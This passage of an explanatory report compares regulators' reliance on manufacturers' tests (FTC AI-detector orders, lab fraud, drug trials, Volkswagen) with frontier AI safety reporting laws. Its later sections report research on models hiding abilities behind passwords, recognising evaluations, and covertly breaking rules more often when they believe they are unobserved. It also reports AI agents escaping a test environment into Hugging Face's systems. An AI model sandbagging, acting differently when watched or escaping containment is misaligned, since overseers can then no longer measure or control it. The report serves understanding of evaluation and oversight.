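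The FTC called the students' results "independent testing." The students were independent of Workado, but they were evaluating a model they had developed themselves. They were not selling subscriptions, and they published the model's good results along with its poor results on unfamiliar text, which gave the FTC most of its case.

### What Workado must now keep

The commissioners voted 3–0 to make the settlement final in August 2025, as the FTC announced. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge ruled on them. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which lasts 20 years, bars the company from making any claim about how well its products detect AI content without competent and reliable evidence. It needs that evidence each time it repeats the claim, so an old test may no longer be enough once people write with newer AI models. Workado paid no fine, but it had to email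 its subscribers about the settlement, and each future violation could cost it up to $53,088.

The record-keeping terms are nearly a specification for a developer-run evaluation. Workado must keep its test data and protocols, its reasons for choosing its methods and metrics, and records of where the data came from and how many items of each type they included. It must document how it kept training data out of the test and why the test data suit the product's expected uses. That last requirement addresses the mistake that produced the 98.3 percent claim. Workado must also keep preliminary analyses, including confusion matrices, tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer separately and would have shown the weakness that a single accuracy figure hides.

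For five years after it last makes a claim, Workado must also keep any test or complaint in its possession that casts doubt on the claim. Unlike a litigant with a consulting expert, it cannot discard unfavorable tests, although it could still avoid running a test it expects to fail.

Customers will see little of this evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement that Workado post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such requirement, though one clause still refers to a "Public Statement" provision. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that independent testing can be part of a company's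 evidence but the order already offered enough protection.

The refusal is defensible for a cheap writing tool, since anyone can test it by pasting in texts of known origin and counting the mistakes. It would be harder to defend for hospital software, because outsiders cannot check a summary without the patient's records.

### IntelliVision and a claim of zero bias

IntelliVision, a California company, advertised its facial-recognition software as having one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias," a claim that is almost impossible to support. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim. According to the FTC's announcement of the final order, the complaint also challenged the company's claims that it had trained the software on millions of faces and that a photo or video could not fool the software. Biometric Update's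 *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the training images came from only about 100,000 people and that NIST test results undercut the company's claims.

A high overall accuracy rate would not support a claim of no bias. If 90 percent of the people in a test belong to one group and the software errs on 1 percent of them, its overall error rate is only 1.9 percent even if it errs on 10 percent of everyone else. The company would need separate error rates for each group, from samples large enough to reveal a difference. No finite test can prove that the difference is exactly zero, but a company could accurately advertise that the groups' error rates differed by less than a stated amount in its test. The order allows IntelliVision to claim a lack of bias only if it has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim, according to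 Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024).

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of past FTC orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. The commissioners finalized the Workado order about a month later, so they apparently did not think that requiring evidence for an accuracy claim was an undue burden. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed fake product reviews. The FTC had accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive others, not of overstating how well the tool worked.

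## Drug studies and diesel emissions: regulators that rely on manufacturers' tests

The FTC usually examines a company's evidence after the company's advertisements have appeared. Regulators of drugs, pesticides and cars want evidence before the product goes on sale, and most of it comes from the manufacturer's own laboratory or one that it pays. They still rely on these tests, even though an American laboratory invented safety data in the 1970s and Volkswagen later sold cars that met emissions limits only during the official test. Both frauds led regulators to change the conditions under which they accept such tests.

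### Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was once the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies for chemical makers, drug companies and others, more than a third of all those done by private American laboratories.

In a typical long-term study, researchers feed rats a chemical for two years and then examine their tissues for tumors. At Industrial Bio-Test, according to a former assistant toxicologist, wild rats got into the rooms and chewed the feet of the caged rats. Some dead animals decomposed so badly that pathologists could learn nothing from them. Staff replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it. The assistant toxicologist testified that he watched Paul Wright, the head of the rat laboratory, make up weights for animals nobody had weighed.

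Wright had come from Monsanto, the laboratory's largest customer, and later returned there as toxicology manager. Monsanto made PCBs, the chemicals at issue in *Joiner*. In 1975 the laboratory sent Monsanto a draft report describing one of the company's PCB products as "slightly tumorigenic." A Monsanto manager asked the laboratory to change the phrase to "does not appear to be carcinogenic," and it did.

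The scheme began to come to light in 1976, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed inconsistent data in one of the laboratory's studies. In 1983 a jury convicted Wright and two former colleagues of fraud. The indictment focused on a study of an antibacterial ingredient in soap. It alleged that the study's report presented rats as having spent 24 months in the study when many had spent far less, and that the report understated how many had died.

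### What the laboratory rules require

The FDA learned from inspections in the 1970s that some of the safety studies it had received were unreliable. In December 1978 it issued rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which cover laboratory and animal studies but not trials in people. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, had also received studies from Industrial Bio-Test. The EPA (1983) set similar standards.

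FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978) requires each study to have an approved written protocol that states its purpose, methods, doses, measurements and planned statistics. The laboratory may change the protocol, but the study director must sign and date each change and record the reason. An inspector can therefore see whether the laboratory dropped a planned measurement or shortened the study.

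A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work while it is under way, checks the final report against the raw data, and signs a statement giving the dates of its inspections. It also keeps a master schedule of every study at the laboratory, indexed by the substance tested, which FDA inspectors can use to look for studies the company has not mentioned. The unit still works for the laboratory, however, and FDA inspectors have no automatic right to see its records of the problems it found. Quality staff can therefore write more candidly, but inspectors lack the best guide to where to look.

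The laboratory must keep the raw data, and staff may not obscure an original entry when they correct it. It must keep tissue specimens as long as the data so that another pathologist can examine them, though it may discard fragile ones earlier if they deteriorate too much to be useful. If a study lasts more than four weeks, the laboratory keeps a sample from each batch of the test substance so that someone can later check that the product on sale is the one it tested. An AI developer could similarly preserve the exact version of the model it evaluated. The retention periods are fairly short, though. A laboratory may discard most records of a study supporting an approved drug two years after the approval, or five years after submitting the results if that comes sooner, even though people may take the drug for decades.

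If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA will not consider its study in support of an application. The company may still have to submit the results, so it cannot use the laboratory's violation as an excuse to withhold unfavorable ones. The FDA can also disqualify a laboratory whose violations affected the validity of its studies, if milder measures would not work. It may then presume that all the laboratory's studies are unacceptable, including earlier ones, and require any company relying on one to show that the violations did not affect it. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid careless laboratories.

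### What the laboratory rules leave out

The rules make fabrication harder, but inspectors can still miss it. Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker whose quality tests came under related manufacturing rules, passed several FDA inspections before investigators discovered large-scale falsification in 2005 (Chromatography Online, 2025).

A laboratory can also follow every rule and still run a study that has little chance of finding harm. Suppose a chemical causes a rare tumor in one rat in 100, and the laboratory gives it to 50 rats. The chance that none of them develops the tumor is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, so finding no tumors would be weak evidence of safety even if the records were flawless. ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of industry testing, objects more broadly that Good Laboratory Practice does not guarantee a study's scientific quality. It argues that after the frauds,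 governments should have set up an independent testing system instead of relying on quality management.

Nor do the rules determine which results the public sees. The consequences of that are clearest in trials of antidepressants.

### What the FDA saw and what doctors read

A company that wants to sell a drug must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. It specifies in advance how it will collect and analyze the data, and later submits the results and the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyze. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal articles about the same trials. The trials covered 12 drugs and more than 12,000 patients.

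| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have thought that 94 percent had succeeded, whereas the FDA's figure was 51 percent. In the 11 unsuccessful trials that were published as positive, the drug had not done significantly better than a placebo on the main outcome named in the protocol. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result.

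The selection gave doctors reason to believe the drugs were about a third more effective than they were. In the journals, patients on the drugs improved by 0.41 standard deviations more than patients on a placebo. Across all the trials in the FDA's records, the difference was 0.31, so the drugs did have an average benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavorable studies to journals or the journals had rejected them.

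The FDA and the doctors relied on the same trials, which the drugs' sponsors had submitted for approval. The FDA had a more accurate picture because it had the full list of trials, their original plans and the data. Peer review did not make up for the doctors' lack of this information, which weakens Judge Sutton's argument in *Gissantaner* that peer review can supply the independence that a developer's own studies lack.

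### Trial registration

Public registration is meant to give everyone some of the information the FDA has. Before enrolling patients, the sponsor posts an entry that describes the trial and names its main outcome. If no results appear, outsiders still know that the trial took place, and if an article highlights a different outcome, they can see that it differs from the registered one.

The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post results.

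Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA again judged half the trials positive, and all 15 appeared accurately in journals. Seven of the 15 negative trials also appeared accurately, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. Six others went unpublished, and the company combined the last two in a single article that reported a positive result.

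All 22 trials with a public registry number reached a journal in some form, compared with two of the eight without one. This is consistent with registration making trials harder to withhold. But the sample is small, and five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, so its manufacturer's habits may explain much of the difference.

Registration also depends on enforcement. By the 2022 update, sponsors had accrued more than $5 billion in potential fines for missing results, and the government had not collected them. Even accurate results can come with a misleading summary. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 depression trials and found 15 negative trials whose articles reported the planned outcome honestly. Five of those articles still concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked.

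AI developers have no comparable public list of planned evaluations. A reader who sees five good benchmark results usually can't tell how many tests the company ran.

### Does the sponsor's money cause the better result?

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) is a systematic review of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with independent studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable efficacy results (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies were favorable, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), although Cochrane rated the evidence for this as low quality.

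The usual checklists for judging a trial did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies scored about as well as others on most items, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). A judge or regulator who checks only that a company used sound methods could therefore miss whatever produces the favorable results.

The review's claim that sponsorship "leads to" favorable results is stronger than its evidence supports, because nobody assigned sponsors to drugs at random. Companies may invest in better drugs, whose trials would succeed more often even if everyone reported honestly. They may also compare their drugs with weak competitors, which would favor the sponsor without any false data.

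Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, comes closer to isolating the effect of funding by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor, which competed with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a manufacturer's involvement raised its drug's measured advantage over the other treatments in the trial by 0.17 standard deviations, about half of the average advantage.

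The comparison rules out better drugs as the explanation for the effect, although Oostrom found that companies do fund better drugs and also choose weaker competitors. Differences in dose, trial length and patients' characteristics explained almost none of the effect. Unpublished trials explained much more, perhaps as much as 90 percent, but that estimate depends on strong assumptions about those trials. The effect also shrank after journals began to require trial registration in 2005, but other reforms came in around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

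If most of the bias comes from unpublished results, a regulator can remove much of it while still letting companies run their own trials. To do this, the regulator needs to know about every trial, including the ones that failed.

### Volkswagen

Complete and honest test records would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. In Europe and the United States, manufacturers did most of the emissions testing needed to sell a car. The car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds, and instruments analyzed the exhaust.

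In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The group hoped to show Europe that diesel cars could meet America's stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease, and it wasn't looking for fraud.

The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them over five routes in California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both Volkswagens met the limit in a state laboratory. A BMW X5 stayed at or below the limit on the road except on a hilly rural route, which made faulty instruments or unreasonably hard routes an unlikely explanation for the Volkswagens' results.

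Three cars were too few to describe a whole fleet, but the results led regulators to question Volkswagen. The company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars to update their software. The California Air Resources Board then tested an updated car, repeating the middle part of the official test instead of following the usual sequence. Nitrogen oxide emissions kept rising, even though the equipment that should have removed them was warm enough to work.

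In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software could detect the official emissions test. The software monitored steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the test, the car turned its emissions controls fully on. Otherwise it reduced them, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. The company had sold nearly half a million such cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

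An audit of the test records would probably have found nothing wrong, since the instruments worked and a government laboratory got the same result. In PCAST's terms the test was repeatable and reproducible, but it did not measure how the cars behaved on the road. (Some AI models can also tell when they are being tested, even if nobody designed them to.)

Regulators had some warning. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled American allegations that their engines polluted more on the highway than in the official test. That settlement paid for some of West Virginia University's early work on portable instruments. In 2011 the European Commission's own scientists reported that diesel cars far exceeded the emissions limits on the road. But the official test for cars still took place in the laboratory, so a car could go on sale even if it exceeded the limits on the road.

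### How emissions testing changed

Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as a laboratory test. At first, a diesel car could emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer in the road test, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. Part of that allowance covered measurement error, but much of it was there to give manufacturers time to adapt. The EU has since cut the multiple to 1.1 for new models.

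A road test also has published limits, such as a permitted temperature range, and a manufacturer can design for those. Volkswagen installed software to correct the original fraud, but the software kept a car's emissions controls fully effective only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. In July 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that it was a prohibited defeat device, the legal term for a feature that weakens emissions controls in normal use.

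The EU also changed who checks cars. Before the scandal, a manufacturer could choose which country's authority would approve a model for sale throughout the EU and pay a private firm to do or witness the tests. Manufacturers still pay for testing, but since September 2020 national authorities have had to test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The European Commission can run its own tests, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to 30,000 euros per car.

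The EPA kept its standard laboratory test but made the rest of its testing less predictable. A week after it announced the Volkswagen violations, it told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions a driver could reasonably encounter, without saying what the tests would be. A manufacturer that knows only the general conditions of a test has to make a car that works across all of them. Through the new testing, the EPA found undisclosed software in Fiat Chrysler diesel vehicles. In January 2017 it accused the company of using the software, which it said raised emissions from about 104,000 vehicles.

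### Why regulators still rely on manufacturers

Manufacturers know their products best and can test them long before an outsider could obtain one. They also pay for much of the testing. Oostrom cites estimates that a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average and that industry funds about 70 percent of trials. If governments ran them all, taxpayers would pay to test products that often fail, while companies kept the profits from those that succeeded. Reanalyzing a company's data or repeating a sample of its tests costs a regulator much less.

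One compromise is for the manufacturer to pay for the tests and the regulator to choose the laboratory. This would have made it harder for Monsanto to influence Industrial Bio-Test, because the laboratory would not have relied on Monsanto for its next contract. It would not have caught Volkswagen, whose cars passed in California's own laboratory, so regulators there needed to change the test more than they needed to change who ran it.

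To deter cheating, penalties have to be large when the chance of detection is small. If a company expects to save $1 billion by cheating and thinks it has a 5 percent chance of getting caught, only a penalty above $20 billion would make it expect to lose money. If surprise tests raised the chance to 50 percent, a penalty above $2 billion would be enough. Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger sums to buy back cars and compensate owners. American courts also sent two of its employees to prison, which matters because a manager may not care much about a fine that shareholders will pay.

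A regulator that approves products in advance can also withhold approval. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year. It admitted using the software only after the EPA and California made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions.

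## Frontier safety reports: what developers must tell regulators

An AI developer can release a general-purpose model in the European Union or the United States without the approval that drug makers and car makers need before they can sell a product. Lawmakers have instead begun to require developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, to assess them for a few extreme dangers and report some of what they find. These dangers include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control.

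### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU AI Act sets extra duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

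Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on how it ran and scored each evaluation and how it elicited the model's capabilities, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples are useful because a developer choosing its own examples could leave out answers its graders had mishandled. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

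The Code also requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. Few people outside AI companies can do this work, so developers may often use the second exception. A company that negligently gives the Commission misleading information risks the same fine as one that breaks the main duties.

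California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose any role outside evaluators played. The developer must also report to a state agency, normally every three months, on risks from using its models internally, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It does not have to hire outside evaluators, though Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits.

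New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model below New York's threshold and would not have to report on it.

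The New York report needs to contain only "summaries" of the assessments and their results, and the extent of third parties' involvement. A company could comply without publishing test questions or error counts. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it keeps the unredacted information for five years. But the act does not impose a general duty to keep raw test results, like the one toxicology laboratories have. The state's Department of Financial Services can add rules.

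| Rules | Who tests | Who sees the results | Outside evaluators | Highest penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer and outside evaluators | AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | Required by the Code, with exceptions | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Public | Optional | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Public | Optional | $1 million, then $3 million |

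Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers added this exemption to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. The exemption resembles the FTC's reasonable-basis rule, since a company that ran no tests would struggle to show that its claim was reasonable. But the penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by New York's main duties.

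A commenter on *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does*, a LessWrong post, objected that the prohibition gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, but it applies less to the required reports, which companies cannot omit but may make vaguer.

In New York, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

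### Audits and federal preemption

Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Under an act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The auditor must have appropriate experience and access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). However, the auditor checks compliance, and can confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without learning whether those tests could have detected a dangerous capability.

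New York may add a stronger check. In late October 2026, two legislators introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, under which state-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) quotes Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which lobbies for AI safety laws, who says examiners need the same technical background as company researchers. Snyder pointed to a July incident in which AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Outside researchers who investigated the incident had only a few days and limited access to company information.

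Congress could override all of these state laws. An executive order cannot repeal them, but one that President Trump signed in December 2025 tells federal agencies to challenge burdensome ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend state laws aimed at the development of AI models. It would also have the government license independent organizations to audit large developers, which might give regulators better evidence than most states now require. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state laws. Neither draft appears to have become law, and in November New York was still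 preparing to enforce its act.

### Showing that a model cannot do something

The claim that matters most in these reports is usually negative, for example that a model cannot give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The argument for it tends to have this form:

1. A model with the dangerous capability would score at least some threshold on this test.
2. The model scored below the threshold.
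3. So the model lacks the capability.

The first step is the weak point, because a capable model reaches the threshold only if the testers draw out its abilities. Suppose human experts score 40 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the developer treats any lower score as safe. Its staff ask each question once, with a plain prompt, and the model scores 30 percent. A user who gave the same model a search tool and let it compare ten draft answers might get 45 percent. The developer would then have reported an accurate score but wrongly concluded that the model was below the threshold.

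OpenAI acknowledged in its report on o3, a 2025 model, that evaluations give "a lower bound for potential capabilities." A lower bound is good evidence that a model can do something. To support the claim that a model cannot do something, the developer also needs evidence that better elicitation would not have raised the score much. It must also rule out refusals as the cause of the low score, since refusals can hide a dangerous ability just as they can hide memorized text.

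The EU's Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, including further training of the model where useful, and to match what realistic misusers could achieve. That standard rises after release, because users discover new techniques and other developers build better tools around the model. A score just under the threshold on release day is therefore weak support for a claim that has to hold for a year. The problem is worst for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot withdraw them.

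A positive control would help here, as it would in a test for memorized text. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. A developer could run its own elicitation procedure on a locked model and report how much of the known ability it recovered. If it recovered half, readers would know to distrust a low score from the same procedure. An ability hidden by training may be easier or harder to elicit than one that requires better tools, so success would not prove that the procedure always works.

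### STREAM and three model reports

A reader can judge elicitation only if the developer describes it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a report should contain when it uses a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) to assess chemical or biological risk. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

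| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which danger the test concerns, what score would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | How many questions there are, how graders scored them and how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, which safeguards were active, and the prompts, tools and techniques |
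| Performance | Average and best scores, uncertainty, number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts did on the same test, or why no such comparison was possible |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and any notable disagreement about it |

STREAM rates the report rather than the test, so a thorough description of a useless test would score well. If publishing a detail could help someone build a weapon, STREAM lets the developer give it instead to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement about it. NIST's reviewers of DNA software turned down a similar role because readers would have had to trust them instead of the laboratories. The arrangement is easier to defend here because publishing the details could be dangerous, which is not true of a DNA laboratory's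 likelihood ratios.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. Two of them scored most of the evaluations separately before the group settled disagreements. The group also invited the companies to object.

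Some criteria are alternatives to each other, which leaves 23 for the reports as a whole. At least one report fully met eight of these, and at least one partly met another eight. But the good practices were spread across the reports. For its best-documented test, the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19 that applied. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

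None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete statement of what results would have changed their conclusions. These omissions are serious because a reader needs the last two items to check a claim that a capability is absent.

The comparison includes an example of how much a test's format can matter. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. The easier format had hidden an improvement in an ability that matters for biological risk. SecureBio published its recommendation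 after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI did not ignore it. OpenAI stated in the report which format it used, but not what that format might conceal.

The Gemini report compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of that test. The Claude report described one private 33-question test of weapons knowledge but gave no example question. With so few questions, a score of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, not counting any doubt about what the questions measure.

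All three reports came out before STREAM, and the researchers chose companies that already disclosed more than most. The findings therefore don't show what reports look like in late 2026, and they probably made the industry look better than it was in 2025. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study covering AI benchmarks of every kind, gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. In 96.5 percent of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of these settings and developers supplied none.

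For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organizations had measured the same pair, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold about half the time. Failing to report an evaluation setting does not make a score wrong, but without it nobody can tell which of two conflicting scores to believe.

### Draft guidance and plans made in advance

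In January 2026 NIST published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which gives evaluators general advice on choosing a benchmark that fits their purpose, running it and reporting the results with suitable qualifications. Following it is voluntary, but it could still matter in court, because the Daubert factors include whether standards control a method's use, and an opposing lawyer could ask why a developer had departed from the guidance. The draft does not cover trials that measure how much a model helps real people with a task, which would often be better evidence than benchmarks of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

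Even a good report written after testing cannot show whether a developer changed its threshold once it knew the score. Reed and colleagues therefore want developers to pre-register, or publish in advance, a set of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk than expected. Developers could still depart from this interpretation, since they may learn something during testing that justifies another one, but they would have to explain the change publicly. Anthropic already published thresholds for individual tests in 2025, but did not say how it would combine the results into a judgment. OpenAI had set thresholds internally.

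Drug trials suggest that registering test plans in advance would help, but only to a point. A company could run the test privately, see the score and then register its plan. This is harder to hide in medicine because a trial involves hospitals, patients and months of recruitment, all of which leave traces, whereas a developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon. A regulator could make late registration harder by requiring the plan before the final training stage begins and asking for the logs of all earlier runs.

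### Scores that mislead even when the report is complete

A model that has memorized a benchmark's answers from its training data can score well without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues wrote more than 1,200 new problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored about the same on both sets.

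Whether contamination makes a model look safer or more dangerous depends on the claim being tested. Memorized answers to a test of dangerous knowledge make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. A model trained on the prompts in a refusal test will look safer than it is. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes voiding a benchmark once its contamination reaches 0.40. If that number is the share of questions the model has seen, the rule is lenient. A model that knew the answers to 39 percent of the questions and could solve 30 percent of the others would score 57 percent, and the result would still count.

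**Evaluation awareness.** Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

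Models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and other researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained o3 to stop covertly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of this covert behavior in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered that belief, covert behavior became less common if the model thought it was being tested and more common if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

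New York's law requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behavior. The exception is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason not to run those evaluations. But it also means that regulators will usually learn of deception in these evaluations only if the developer includes it in a summary.

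**Selective runs.** *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if the variants are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of 27 equally good variants will score about 4 points too high on average. Some of Meta's variants were presumably better than others, so luck need not explain the whole gain. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer would be tempted to pick the lowest score instead. Neither state law clearly requires developers to list every run, although a report that presented the lowest of 27 scores as typical would probably count as misleading.

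Models with similar benchmark scores can perform very differently on real work, so a regulator should not assume that two models just below the same safety threshold are equally safe. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research, with the results graded by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This evidence is limited because the tasks came from one small organization and none involved anything dangerous.

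### Google's training accident

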